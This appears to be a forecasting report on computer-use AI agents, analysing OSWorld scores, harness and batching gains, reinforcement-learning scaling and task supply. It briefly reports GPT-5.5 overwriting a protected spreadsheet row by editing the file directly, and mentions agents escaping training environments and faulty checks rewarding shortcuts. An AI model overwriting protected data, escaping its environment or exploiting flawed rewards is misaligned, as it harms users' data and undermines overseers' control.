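Epoch AI estimates that an agent with code tools can avoid much or all of the clicking in about 45% of OSWorld tasks. It found that agents with these tools scored considerably higher than those that only click.

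CoAct-1, which led the results in August 2025, could both click and write code. The official results don't include a run of CoAct-1 without code, so the closest comparison is Agent S2.5, a system from the same week that didn't use code. With 100 steps, CoAct-1 scored 59.9% and Agent S2.5 scored 56.0%. With 15 steps, they scored 39.8% and 39.0%. The two systems may use different models, so at most this comparison shows that code did not bring a gain comparable to the one o3 got from more accurate clicking.

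*Towards Universal Digital Agents* placed two commercial coding agents inside the OSWorld machines and gave them the tasks with no special method for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of them, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. After an audit of the results, these figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models scored 78.7% and 78.0% when they worked through the screen.

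Even the unaudited scores exceed the 45% that Epoch AI's estimate implies. Some of the difference could come from the 8% of tasks that are impossible. The audited scores suggest that coding agents can do much more of OSWorld without clicking than Epoch AI's reviewers expected. So a high OSWorld score is weaker evidence of skill with windows and menus than the benchmark's name implies.

Scripts also have limits that more practice with code won't remove. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 used the program's on-screen interface and kept the workbook's structure, though it missed an approval. Code, file operations and direct calls to programs already make up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity on the benchmark, so it has little clicking left to replace.

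External tools can also save steps, because a single tool call can replace a series of clicks. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model call functions in other programs. The table compares the results with the official scores without tools.

| Model and step limit | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
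| o3, 15 steps | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| o3, 50 steps | 17.2% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 15 steps | 31.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 50 steps | 43.9% | 43.3% |

The tools helped o3 a good deal under both step limits. They helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly when it was short of steps and made no difference when it had enough steps to finish by clicking. Two teams ran these tests separately, so small differences are uninformative, but the pattern fits the idea that tools mainly save steps and compensate for inaccurate clicking.

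### Batched actions

A harness can also let a model send several actions, such as clicking a field, typing a date and pressing Tab, before it looks at the screen again. *OSWORLD 2.0* compares this with one action per step while keeping the model the same.

| Model and mode | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
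| Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $35.8 |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $33.6 |
| Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76.1 |
| Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72.4 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps and slightly lowered the cost. Binary completion rose by about five tasks out of 108 for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8, gains that chance could easily produce. The partial scores don't settle whether these gains are real, since Opus 4.7's barely moved and Opus 4.8's rose by 5.5 points.

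Part of any real gain may come from the benchmark's 500-step limit. A batch of actions counts as one step, so an agent that uses batches can do more before reaching the limit, and both models did make far more tool calls. Further gains from larger batches look limited, because an agent that acts for longer without looking at the screen is more likely to miss an error or a change.

### Do harness gains recur?

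A forecaster could object that harness gains look like one-time gains only because each example describes a single feature. Developers can add code tools once models can point accurately, and a better memory or a routine for checking work becomes worth adding once models can handle long tasks. On this view, stronger models make further harness improvements possible, so the gains will continue as long as models improve.

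There is good evidence that better harnesses raised scores. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% in Agent S3 in December 2025, with one attempt per task, and the same model scored 76.3% in VLAA-GUI in April 2026, a gain of about ten points. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, found signs of a threshold below which a model is too weak to use a complex harness reliably.

Developers may be able to automate harness design. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a method that improves a harness using the harness's record of past tasks. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the fixed model, the average score on code, web and office tasks rose from 72.4% to 80.8%. Removing the stored instructions for recurring kinds of work lowered performance by 5.3 points, more than removing any other part did. One 8.4-point improvement doesn't show that repeated rounds would keep producing similar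 gains. If they did, harness design would become a scaling driver, with harnesses improving as developers used more computing power.

The opposite view is that stronger models can do without help what they used to need harnesses for. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software that let it edit spreadsheets with code, although its harness included no code tool. GPT-5.5 batches its actions without being told to, whereas the Claude models do so only when the harness offers the option. Developers are also training models in these abilities. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns when to click, when to use a command and when to combine several actions. *OS-Helix* (2026) trains a model on clicking and code together, and in *OpenGCUA* (2026) the model also decides what to keep in its working memory.

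Results from programming support the view that better harnesses help less as models improve. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), compares published scores for the same models in different harnesses. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Scores near the ceiling have less room to differ, but the spread also narrows in log-odds, from about 0.74 to 0.24. *Beyond the Model* found that a full commercial-style harness beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max.

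The comparison for computer use is weaker. Pointer Agent added 9.4 points to Sonnet 4.6 and 5.6 to the stronger Opus 4.7, which is consistent with absorption. But when single runs vary as much as Holo3's did, the 3.8-point difference between the gains is well within run-to-run variation.

As a broader check, the next table uses the verified record to compare the best multi-part system with the best single model at four dates. It excludes systems that make several attempts at each task.

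| Date | Best multi-part system | Best single model | Lead in points | Lead in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Aug 2025 | CoAct-1: 60.8% | Claude Sonnet 4: 43.9% | 16.9 | 0.68 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | UiPath with Opus 4.5: 67.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7: 83.6% | Holo3: 80.4% | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 7 Aug 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent: 90.2% | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | 4.2 | 0.40 |

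The large lead that systems with harnesses held over single models in 2025 disappeared within months, when general models learned to click accurately. A smaller lead of three to four points has remained since, although single models keep overtaking particular systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed CoAct-1 in three months, and Fable 5 passed Pointer Agent in less than two and a half. This smaller lead doesn't measure harness quality alone, because the systems often use different models from the ones beside them in the table, and the leaderboard doesn't list the model Intelligence-Indeed uses.

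Each harness feature gives a one-time gain, and models absorb many of these features, but developers have so far found new ones about as fast as the old ones lose their value. This supports adding a few points to the best single model's score when forecasting. It doesn't support projecting another jump like the one o3 made with Jedi, because that jump corrected a specific weakness that is now less severe in the best models.

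New benchmarks can give harness developers more room to raise scores. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the main official results on OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that only use the screen. That project adds shell commands, and *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compares two harnesses that both offer code, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 as the models. Some common failures also look easy to reduce without changing the model. Dong and colleagues point out that a simple program could detect repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. A harness could use the same check to make the agent try something else. OSWorld 2.0 scores may therefore rise quickly at first because of one-time gains, much as OSWorld scores did in 2025.

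## Does reinforcement learning keep paying as more compute is spent on it?

Each improvement to the harness needs a new idea, but a developer can expand RL by having the model attempt more tasks. How long this keeps improving the agent depends on how much extra compute helps and on the supply of suitable tasks.

### One update, step by step

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives an unusually full account of an RL run for computer use. Alibaba's Qwen team built the model, which has 397 billion parameters, with XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld. It sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. The RL run repeated this cycle 1,000 times:

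1. The training system picks 128 tasks. Each has an instruction, a saved starting state for the machine, and a script that scores the final state between 0 and 1.
2. It restores the starting state on separate machines and has the current model attempt each task 20 times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words and actions partly at random. After discarding runs that broke for technical reasons, the system keeps 16 attempts per task, or up to 2,048 in total.
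3. Each attempt ends after at most 100 turns, and the script gives it a reward.
4. The system compares each reward with the others for the same task: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the model so that the reasoning and actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in the others less likely. A damping rule limits how far one batch can move the model.

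Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a task succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. The Qwen team therefore tries each task eight times before training and keeps only those with one to seven successes. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates each task's success rate throughout training and favours tasks near 50%.

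### Why RL costs more on a computer than on text

When a model practices mathematics, it writes an answer and a program checks it almost at once. A computer-use agent needs a machine to itself for the whole attempt and has to wait for the software after every action.

*Qwen-CUA* reports a run that lasted about five days and used up to 2,000 machines, which were busy at least three-quarters of the time on average. That is about 180,000 machine-hours for up to 2.56 million attempts, including discarded ones, or roughly four minutes per attempt.

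The table below estimates how much time tasks with more steps take. It assumes ten seconds per step for the model's reasoning, the action and the next screenshot, plus one minute to prepare and check the machine. A 300-step task is close to the typical length in OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls.

| | 30-step task | 300-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 6 minutes | 51 minutes |
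| One update (2,048 attempts) | 205 machine-hours | 1,741 machine-hours |
| 1,000 updates | 205,000 machine-hours | 1.74 million machine-hours |
| Duration with 1,500 machines busy | 6 days | 48 days |

Long tasks also give the model less to learn from. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the last of 300 steps ruins the result, training also discourages the 299 correct ones. This averages out over many attempts, but a longer task needs more of them.

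Successes are also rarer on long tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time, practically every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. At a 5% success rate, 44% of groups contain no successes, and at 1%, 85% do. Producing a group the agent can learn from therefore takes about 15 times as much machine time with 300-step attempts at a 5% success rate as with 30-step attempts at 50%.

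Developers have found several ways to make this training more efficient. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets parallel attempts share running programs and keeps only the changing data separate. With eight parallel attempts, this completed 3.1 times as many attempts per hour on OSWorld. Lv and colleagues made training 2.83 times as fast by processing several recent screenshots together instead of treating every step as a separate example. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents rather than computer-use agents, starts with short attempts and lengthens them as the model improves, because an untrained model wastes most of a long attempt.

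Some projects also replace the single reward at the end of each attempt. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), another model grades individual steps, so an agent can learn from the good parts of a failed attempt. But a single reward can be enough. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a single reward on only 90 tasks reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test in which agents control simulated apps through code. The paper attributes the result to collecting groups of attempts with mixed outcomes and keeping the model from drifting too far during training.

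Savings like these are one-time gains, because a developer can stop duplicating software only once. They still matter for a forecast of the next year or two, since a threefold saving on machines lets the developer run many more attempts.

### What RL has added to computer-use scores

Early results don't show how much RL contributed to agents' scores, because the agents started from different base models. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenCUA-72B, which learned from human demonstrations without RL, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Lv and colleagues report scores of 48.0% and 53.1% for the agents described in *ComputerRL* (2025) and *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which were trained with large-scale RL. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports 56.7%, mostly from learning on stored attempts.

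Scores for the same model before and after training are more informative. Most projects first fine-tune the model to imitate successful demonstrations and then apply RL. Some publish scores only for the two stages together.

| Source | Base model | What was added | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Fine-tuning and RL | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
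| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Fine-tuning and RL | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Fine-tuning and RL | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Fine-tuning and RL | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Whole training method | OSWorld | 41.8% | 68.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | RL only | OSWorld | 22.2% | 26.0% |
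| *Qwen-CUA* | 397B Qwen model | RL only, final round | Its own held-out tasks | 73.4% | 77.0% |

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from November, also reports gains on desktop and web tasks at all three of its model sizes after fine-tuning and RL. In the two projects in the table that measured the RL stage alone, RL added just under four points. The smaller model in *CUA-Gym* is an exception in that RL probably produced its whole gain, since the fine-tuned version that RL started from scored about 53%, slightly below the base model.

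These figures may understate the value of RL, because its benefits can show up later as gains from fine-tuning. After each round of training, the Qwen team uses the new model to find weak areas, collects better demonstrations for them, and fine-tunes again from an earlier version. Qwen-CUA, the result of the full process, has a self-reported score of 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7. RL contributed to that 12.9-point difference, but so did human demonstrations and improved teacher models. *Qwen-CUA* also cautions against reading its chart of successive rounds as a scaling curve.

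The largest gain in the table, 26.9 points in *SCALECUA*, shows improvement on new tasks in familiar software, because the generated training tasks cover all ten of OSWorld's application areas. It doesn't show how the agent would do with software it had never used.

*CUA-Gym* offers a better test of this because its training sites include none of WebArena's sites. On WebArena, the smaller model gained 3.7 points, about half its gain on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger model gained 2.0, about a fifth of its gain. Some of what the models learned carries over, but OSWorld gains from RL seem to be poor predictors of gains on unfamiliar software. The largest runs used only one random seed each.

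*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* claims broader transfer, citing its model's results in web research, command-line work and programming. Those results suggest the training method works in other areas, but they are weaker evidence that practice with windows and menus makes a model better at programming.

### The shape of the curve

The best general evidence on returns to RL compute comes from language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to scores from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the curve as:

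score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far and r₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A model that starts at 50% with a ceiling of 80% and B = 1 would score 65% at C_mid. Ten times as much compute would raise this to 77.3%, and another tenfold increase would raise it only to 79.7%. Beyond that, more RL compute would improve the model very little unless the developer could raise the ceiling.

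It is hard to tell from the early part of a run where the ceiling is. Suppose a second model has a ceiling of 95% and needs 1.5 times as much compute as the first to reach its midpoint. When both have used a fifth of the compute the first model needs to reach its midpoint, the first scores 55.0% and the second 55.3%, a difference too small to notice in OSWorld results. With 50 times as much compute, they would score 77.3% and 89.1%. The 2025 paper fits its curves only to data from after about 1,500 GPU-hours, and reports that these curves predict the results of much larger runs well.

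The ceiling also depends on the model and the training method. In those experiments, a larger model used a sixth of the RL compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter one. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed the early gains. The curves measure success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the ceiling they describe is for that kind of problem.

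*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, benchmark scores approximately follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But the proof covers only training on a single problem, and the ceiling estimated from a fitted curve may differ from the model's true limit.

Computer-use runs show only parts of such a curve. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. Scores levelled off close to the starting score with the two smaller sets, while training on the largest set reached the highest score and showed no sign of levelling off. In *Qwen-CUA*, the score on held-out tasks peaked at 77.0% after 800 updates and was 76.2% after 1,000. The drop may be noise, but the last 200 updates brought no visible benefit. Both results fit the idea that a model can learn only so much from a given set of tasks.

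### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to compare how its reasoning models improve with more inference compute and with more reinforcement learning (RL) compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart, which extends to o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

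In the ability units used earlier, going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.8, so each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 0.7. If the same rate applied to computer use, a tenfold increase would raise Claude Fable 5 from 86.0% to about 92% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Fable 5.1's binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 41.7% to about 59%. These gains would be worthwhile, but each further gain of 0.7 would require ten times as much RL compute as the last.

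One objection is that the rate depends on the training method. Ord's figures describe the methods OpenAI used up to 2025, and the research on S-curves shows that better methods can change both the ceiling and the steepness of the curve. Another objection is that mathematics may be a poor guide to computer use, where models had much less practice to begin with.

The best verified single-model score on OSWorld-Verified rose by about 1.3 units between Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of 31 October 2025 and Claude Fable 5's of 1 August 2026. As a rough check, RL compute would have had to grow about 70-fold in those nine months to produce this rise alone at Ord's rate. That is possible, but stronger base models and better training methods probably account for much of the rise. The rise therefore doesn't refute Ord, and it shows that overall progress can be fast even if returns to RL compute are slow.

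Ord accepts that increasing RL was cheap while it was a small share of the training cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training (the initial training on text and other data), a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost, and he expected that perhaps one more tenfold increase would be cheap.

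### Was the expansion a one-time gain?

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that RL compute can't keep growing as fast as it has. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released it four months later. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow faster than the total only while it is a small share of it, so Epoch AI expected the two growth rates to converge, probably by 2026.

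Suppose RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months. It catches up after ten months. At Ord's rate, RL compute adds about 2.1 units of ability a year before that point and 0.4 a year afterwards. At the slower rate, a year of RL growth would raise an agent from 86% to about 90% on a short-task benchmark, or from 42% to 52% on a harder one. Better training methods and stronger base models would add to this.

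The switch to this kind of training produced a one-time gain, because developers can refine the method but can't introduce it again. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's advantage over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, came from a new training method rather than from a lot more training compute.

The leading companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute, so it is hard to confirm whether the expansion has ended. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. If so, most of the cheap expansion of RL as a whole was probably over by late 2026.

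Computer use may be different, because developers can give it a larger share of a fixed RL budget. The final RL run for Qwen-CUA used about 61,440 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations by the method Epoch AI used for an Nvidia model. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 1,500 times as many. A developer could therefore greatly expand RL for computer use by moving compute from mathematics and programming, even if total RL compute grew slowly.

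At Ord's rate, a 1,500-fold increase would add about 2.2 units of ability, enough to raise Qwen-CUA's binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 18.5% to about 67%. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because leading companies may have already made part of the increase and Qwen-CUA's held-out score stopped rising before the end of a far smaller run. The increase would also be another one-time gain, since the share of RL devoted to computer use can't exceed 100%.

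### The supply of tasks and environments

Developers are likely to run short of training tasks before they run short of compute. The Qwen team has about 40,000 checkable tasks, and its final run used 128,000 groups of attempts, so each task came up about three times if the run drew on them all. With 1,500 times more groups and no new tasks, each would come up about 4,800 times. A model trained that way would probably learn those particular tasks better than the general skills. Some of the extra compute could go to larger models or longer attempts, but those would still need suitable tasks.

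Writing a task by hand can take an expert several hours, because the instruction, the starting files and the checking script all have to match. Wang and colleagues had AI models do most of this work. One model sets up the machine as it should be before the task and after it. Another writes the checking script without seeing how the first model produced those two states, so that the script tests the result rather than the method. Both revise their work until the script correctly distinguishes the two states. Other models then review the task, and a trial run confirms that an agent can complete it. The process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, including 94 imitation web applications.

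Generating tasks automatically still wastes a lot of work and leaves errors. Lv and colleagues generated over 24,000 tasks but kept only about 3,000 for RL. In a sample, the checking scripts agreed with human experts 82.5% of the time. When a script is wrong, training can discourage correct work or reward mistakes and shortcuts. Longer tasks are harder to check accurately because they need more checks, each of which can be wrong.

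The supply of tasks also has to change as models improve, since tasks that a model always completes teach it nothing. Lv and colleagues split failed tasks into easier parts and combine solved ones into harder tasks, using the model's attempts as a guide. Adding these tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%. The Qwen team builds long tasks in phases and checks the machine's state after each phase. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes saving the machine's state at verified milestones so that later attempts can start from there. These methods turn computing power into new training tasks, which RL would need to keep improving models as compute grows.

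The variety of training environments matters as well as the amount of data, though there is little evidence on how much. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 demonstrations from 10 environments and another on 3,000 from 80. The second model did modestly better, and doubling the number of demonstrations across the 80 environments produced a considerably larger gain. They conclude that more data can't replace variety, but they didn't test a larger set from only 10 environments. They also used fine-tuning instead of RL, because repeating the experiment with RL would have cost too much.

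The imitation applications in *CUA-Gym* have no real logins, network delays, usage limits or rare server failures, all of which an unattended agent would meet at work. Training on real websites would expose agents to these difficulties, but a developer can't reset a live shop or bank to the same state thousands of times. More RL on imitation sites may therefore raise benchmark scores faster than it improves reliability on real ones.

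### The effect of a pause in training

Developers may also pause RL for safety reasons, for instance if an agent gets outside its training environment. A short pause would change a forecast very little. If RL compute is growing fourfold a year, a one-month pause leaves it 11% lower than it would have been. At Ord's rate, that would lower the forecast by less than half a point on OSWorld-Verified at current scores and by about one point of binary completion on OSWorld 2.0.

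New restrictions after a pause could matter more than the lost time. If a developer cut off agents' internet access or limited their tools during training, the agents would get less practice with the open-ended work that imitation environments already cover poorly. A pause could also delay the release of a finished model much longer than it delays training. A forecast of what users can run would have to allow for both delays.

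## How much do stronger base models bring?

Developers also raise scores by replacing the model every few months. The best way to measure what a new model adds is to change the model and keep the harness the same. The resulting gain still includes the effect of everything the developer did to the model, including RL for computer use, so it is an upper bound on the stronger base model's contribution.

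### New models in the same harness

The longest series of this kind is Anthropic's models on OSWorld-Verified, working from screenshots alone with a limit of 100 steps. The scores in the table come from Yutori, and each gain is converted into the ability units used earlier. The 43.9% quoted earlier for Sonnet 4 came from a run with 50 steps.

| Model | Score | Gain in ability over the row above |
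| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | +0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | +0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | +0.20 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and Opus 5 from July 2026, so the models gained 2.2 units in 17 months, or about 1.5 a year. The conditions may not have been identical for all the models. The entries for Opus 5 and Fable 5 carry a "1m" tag, which probably means these models could process a million tokens of text and images at once, which would give them more room for the history of a task.

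Some multi-part systems have also run with more than one model. These scores come from the same leaderboard.

| Harness | Change of model | Scores | Change in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1 | o3 to GPT-5 | 53.1% to 63.4% | +0.43 |
| UiPath Screen Agent, 50 steps | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.6% to 64.4% | +0.45 |
| Agent S3, one attempt per task | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% to 66.0% | +0.15 |
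| Pointer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 81.5% to 83.6% | +0.15 |

The Agent S3 comparison is the most reliable, because it averages ten runs with GPT-5 and five with Opus 4.5. The 3.4-point gap is about five times its standard error. Switching from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 raised ability three times as much in UiPath's harness. Agent S3 can write code and UiPath's agent can't, so a model that clicks less accurately may be at less of a disadvantage in Agent S3. UiPath may also have improved its harness in the three months between its two runs.

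As shown earlier, Pointer Agent also added more to Sonnet 4.6 than to the stronger Opus 4.7. A good harness seems to partly make up for a weaker model, so a forecaster can't simply add the gain from a new model to the gain from a new harness.

Changing the model also affects performance on live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on 100 tasks in the company's open-source harness, 12 points more than GPT-5.5.

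### New models on long tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* tested six models with one action per step and a limit of 500 steps. The table also shows their scores on the older benchmark. Anthropic measured Opus 4.8's score on that benchmark itself.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | OSWorld 2.0, partial | Output tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 18.5% | 49.3% | 259,500 |
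| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 13.9% | 49.1% | 150,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 70,800 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% | 63,000 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 28,900 |

The three Claude models finished 9, 15 and 20 of the 108 tasks. Chance could explain either increase on its own, since a result near 14% has a standard error of about three points. The 11-task gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is more convincing, at a little over two standard errors.

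Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4.6 while writing fewer tokens, so more thinking doesn't explain its lead. More thinking may explain part of Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7, since Opus 4.8 wrote 72% more tokens. The two Opus models have almost the same partial score, so Opus 4.8 mainly improved by finishing more of the tasks it had partly completed.

Sonnet 4.6 and the three models below it in the table are within about three points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, but on long tasks Sonnet 4.6's partial score is nearly twice theirs. Test conditions account for some of this gap, since Qwen ran without extended reasoning and MiniMax had a lower limit on response length. But Kimi had neither restriction and still scored only 22.1%.

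A likely explanation is that training on short desktop tasks can let a weaker model match a stronger one on those tasks, but not on long ones. Consistent with this, Holo3, a specialized model with only 35 billion parameters, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as Meta's general model Muse Spark 1.1 (80.7%). A high score on this benchmark is therefore no longer good evidence of a strong base model.

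### How far did Claude Opus 5 get?

Claude Opus 5 did much better on long tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its exact score is uncertain. Snorkel AI, a data company that works with the benchmark's team, lists two results for it at maximum effort on its *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, 44.3% and 31.4% of tasks finished, without explaining the difference. Both runs used batched actions, so they should be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6% in that mode. The gain is 1.1 units of ability with the higher figure and 0.6 with the lower.

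Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 doesn't settle the question. It reports 70.57% on OSWorld 2.0, averaged over five runs, and calls this a "first-attempt success rate". But the figure must be a partial score. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's comparison lists Opus 4.8 at 55.7%, which is close to its official partial score of 54.8% and far above its binary completion rate.

The official leaderboard doesn't confirm this either. In September, Yutori noted that the benchmark's team hadn't updated it since 25 June, a month before Anthropic released Opus 5.

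Judging by the partial scores, Snorkel may have used different releases of the benchmark for the two runs. The 31.4% run had a partial score of 68.3%, close to the 70.6% in the system card. The 44.3% run had a partial score of 77.7%, closer to the 75.4% that Anthropic later reported for Opus 5 on the modified August tasks. Until someone confirms this, 31.4% is the safer figure to compare with Opus 4.8.

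OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra doesn't belong in this series because it is a partial score on the offline part of the August tasks. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI's figures for the same offline tasks are 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra leads Opus 5 by about two points. Comparing Astra's partial score with Opus 5's 44.3% binary completion would make the lead look like about 28 points.

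### Why a stronger base model should help

Long computer tasks require more understanding than clicking. *OSWORLD 2.0* classifies what agents were doing in each five-step stretch. The shares were 15.5% for visual grounding, 13.8% for working out what a program's tools do, 12.8% for extracting information, and only 10.1% for carrying out actions.

A general model learns much of this before it controls a mouse. It can learn from manuals and forum posts that filtering a spreadsheet hides rows without deleting them, and training on images helps it read a receipt. In the expense-claim task described earlier, the agent has to find account codes in a policy and match receipts to bank charges. It would need the same skills if someone pasted the documents into a chat.

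Small improvements in reliability also compound over a long task, so a stronger model can complete many more tasks even if each of its decisions is only slightly better. The agent in the earlier example, with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checks, finished a quarter of its tasks. At 98% per check, it would finish 58%.

*OSWORLD 2.0* argues that progress depends less on larger models than on agents' ability to follow a changing screen, remember the state of a whole task, and catch their own mistakes. The agents it tested spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors.

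This argument is strongest for tasks where the screen keeps changing. A larger model that thinks longer before each click could do worse at clicking a moving pop-up window. Knowing when to ask the user is also partly a habit, which even a very capable model could lack if it wasn't trained for it. But each of these challenges appears in only six of the 108 tasks.

Other weaknesses are much more common. Inferring unstated information and keeping track of many items each appear in 43 tasks, and a stronger base model could plausibly help with both. Even in its lower result, Opus 5 finished about 12 more tasks than Opus 4.8. This suggests that new models can overcome some of these weaknesses, although Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 specifically on them.

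Models also differ in what they are good at, which a single measure of general strength doesn't show. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision, with partial scores of 51.2% and 43.9%. Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1% on the few tasks that require asking the user questions.

### When computer use and general ability diverge

The clearest case of computer use improving faster than general ability is OpenAI's move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 47.3% to 75.0%. The table compares this gain with the same two models' gains on other tests. A unit of ability isn't exactly equivalent across tests, so only the large differences matter.

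| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop software | 47.3% | 75.0% | +1.21 |
| BrowseComp | Hard web searches | 65.8% | 82.7% | +0.91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 52.9% | 73.3% | +0.89 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 62.2% | 75.1% | +0.61 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Mathematics | 40.7% | 47.6% | +0.28 |
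| MMMU-Pro, no tools | Understanding images | 79.5% | 81.2% | +0.11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 55.6% | 57.7% | +0.09 |
| WebArena-Verified | Browser tasks | 65.4% | 67.3% | +0.09 |

Part of the jump came from sharper images. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released between the other two. The score rose to 74.0% when a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. This one-time gain added 0.44 units, about a third of the whole rise. GPT-5.4 scored only one percentage point higher.

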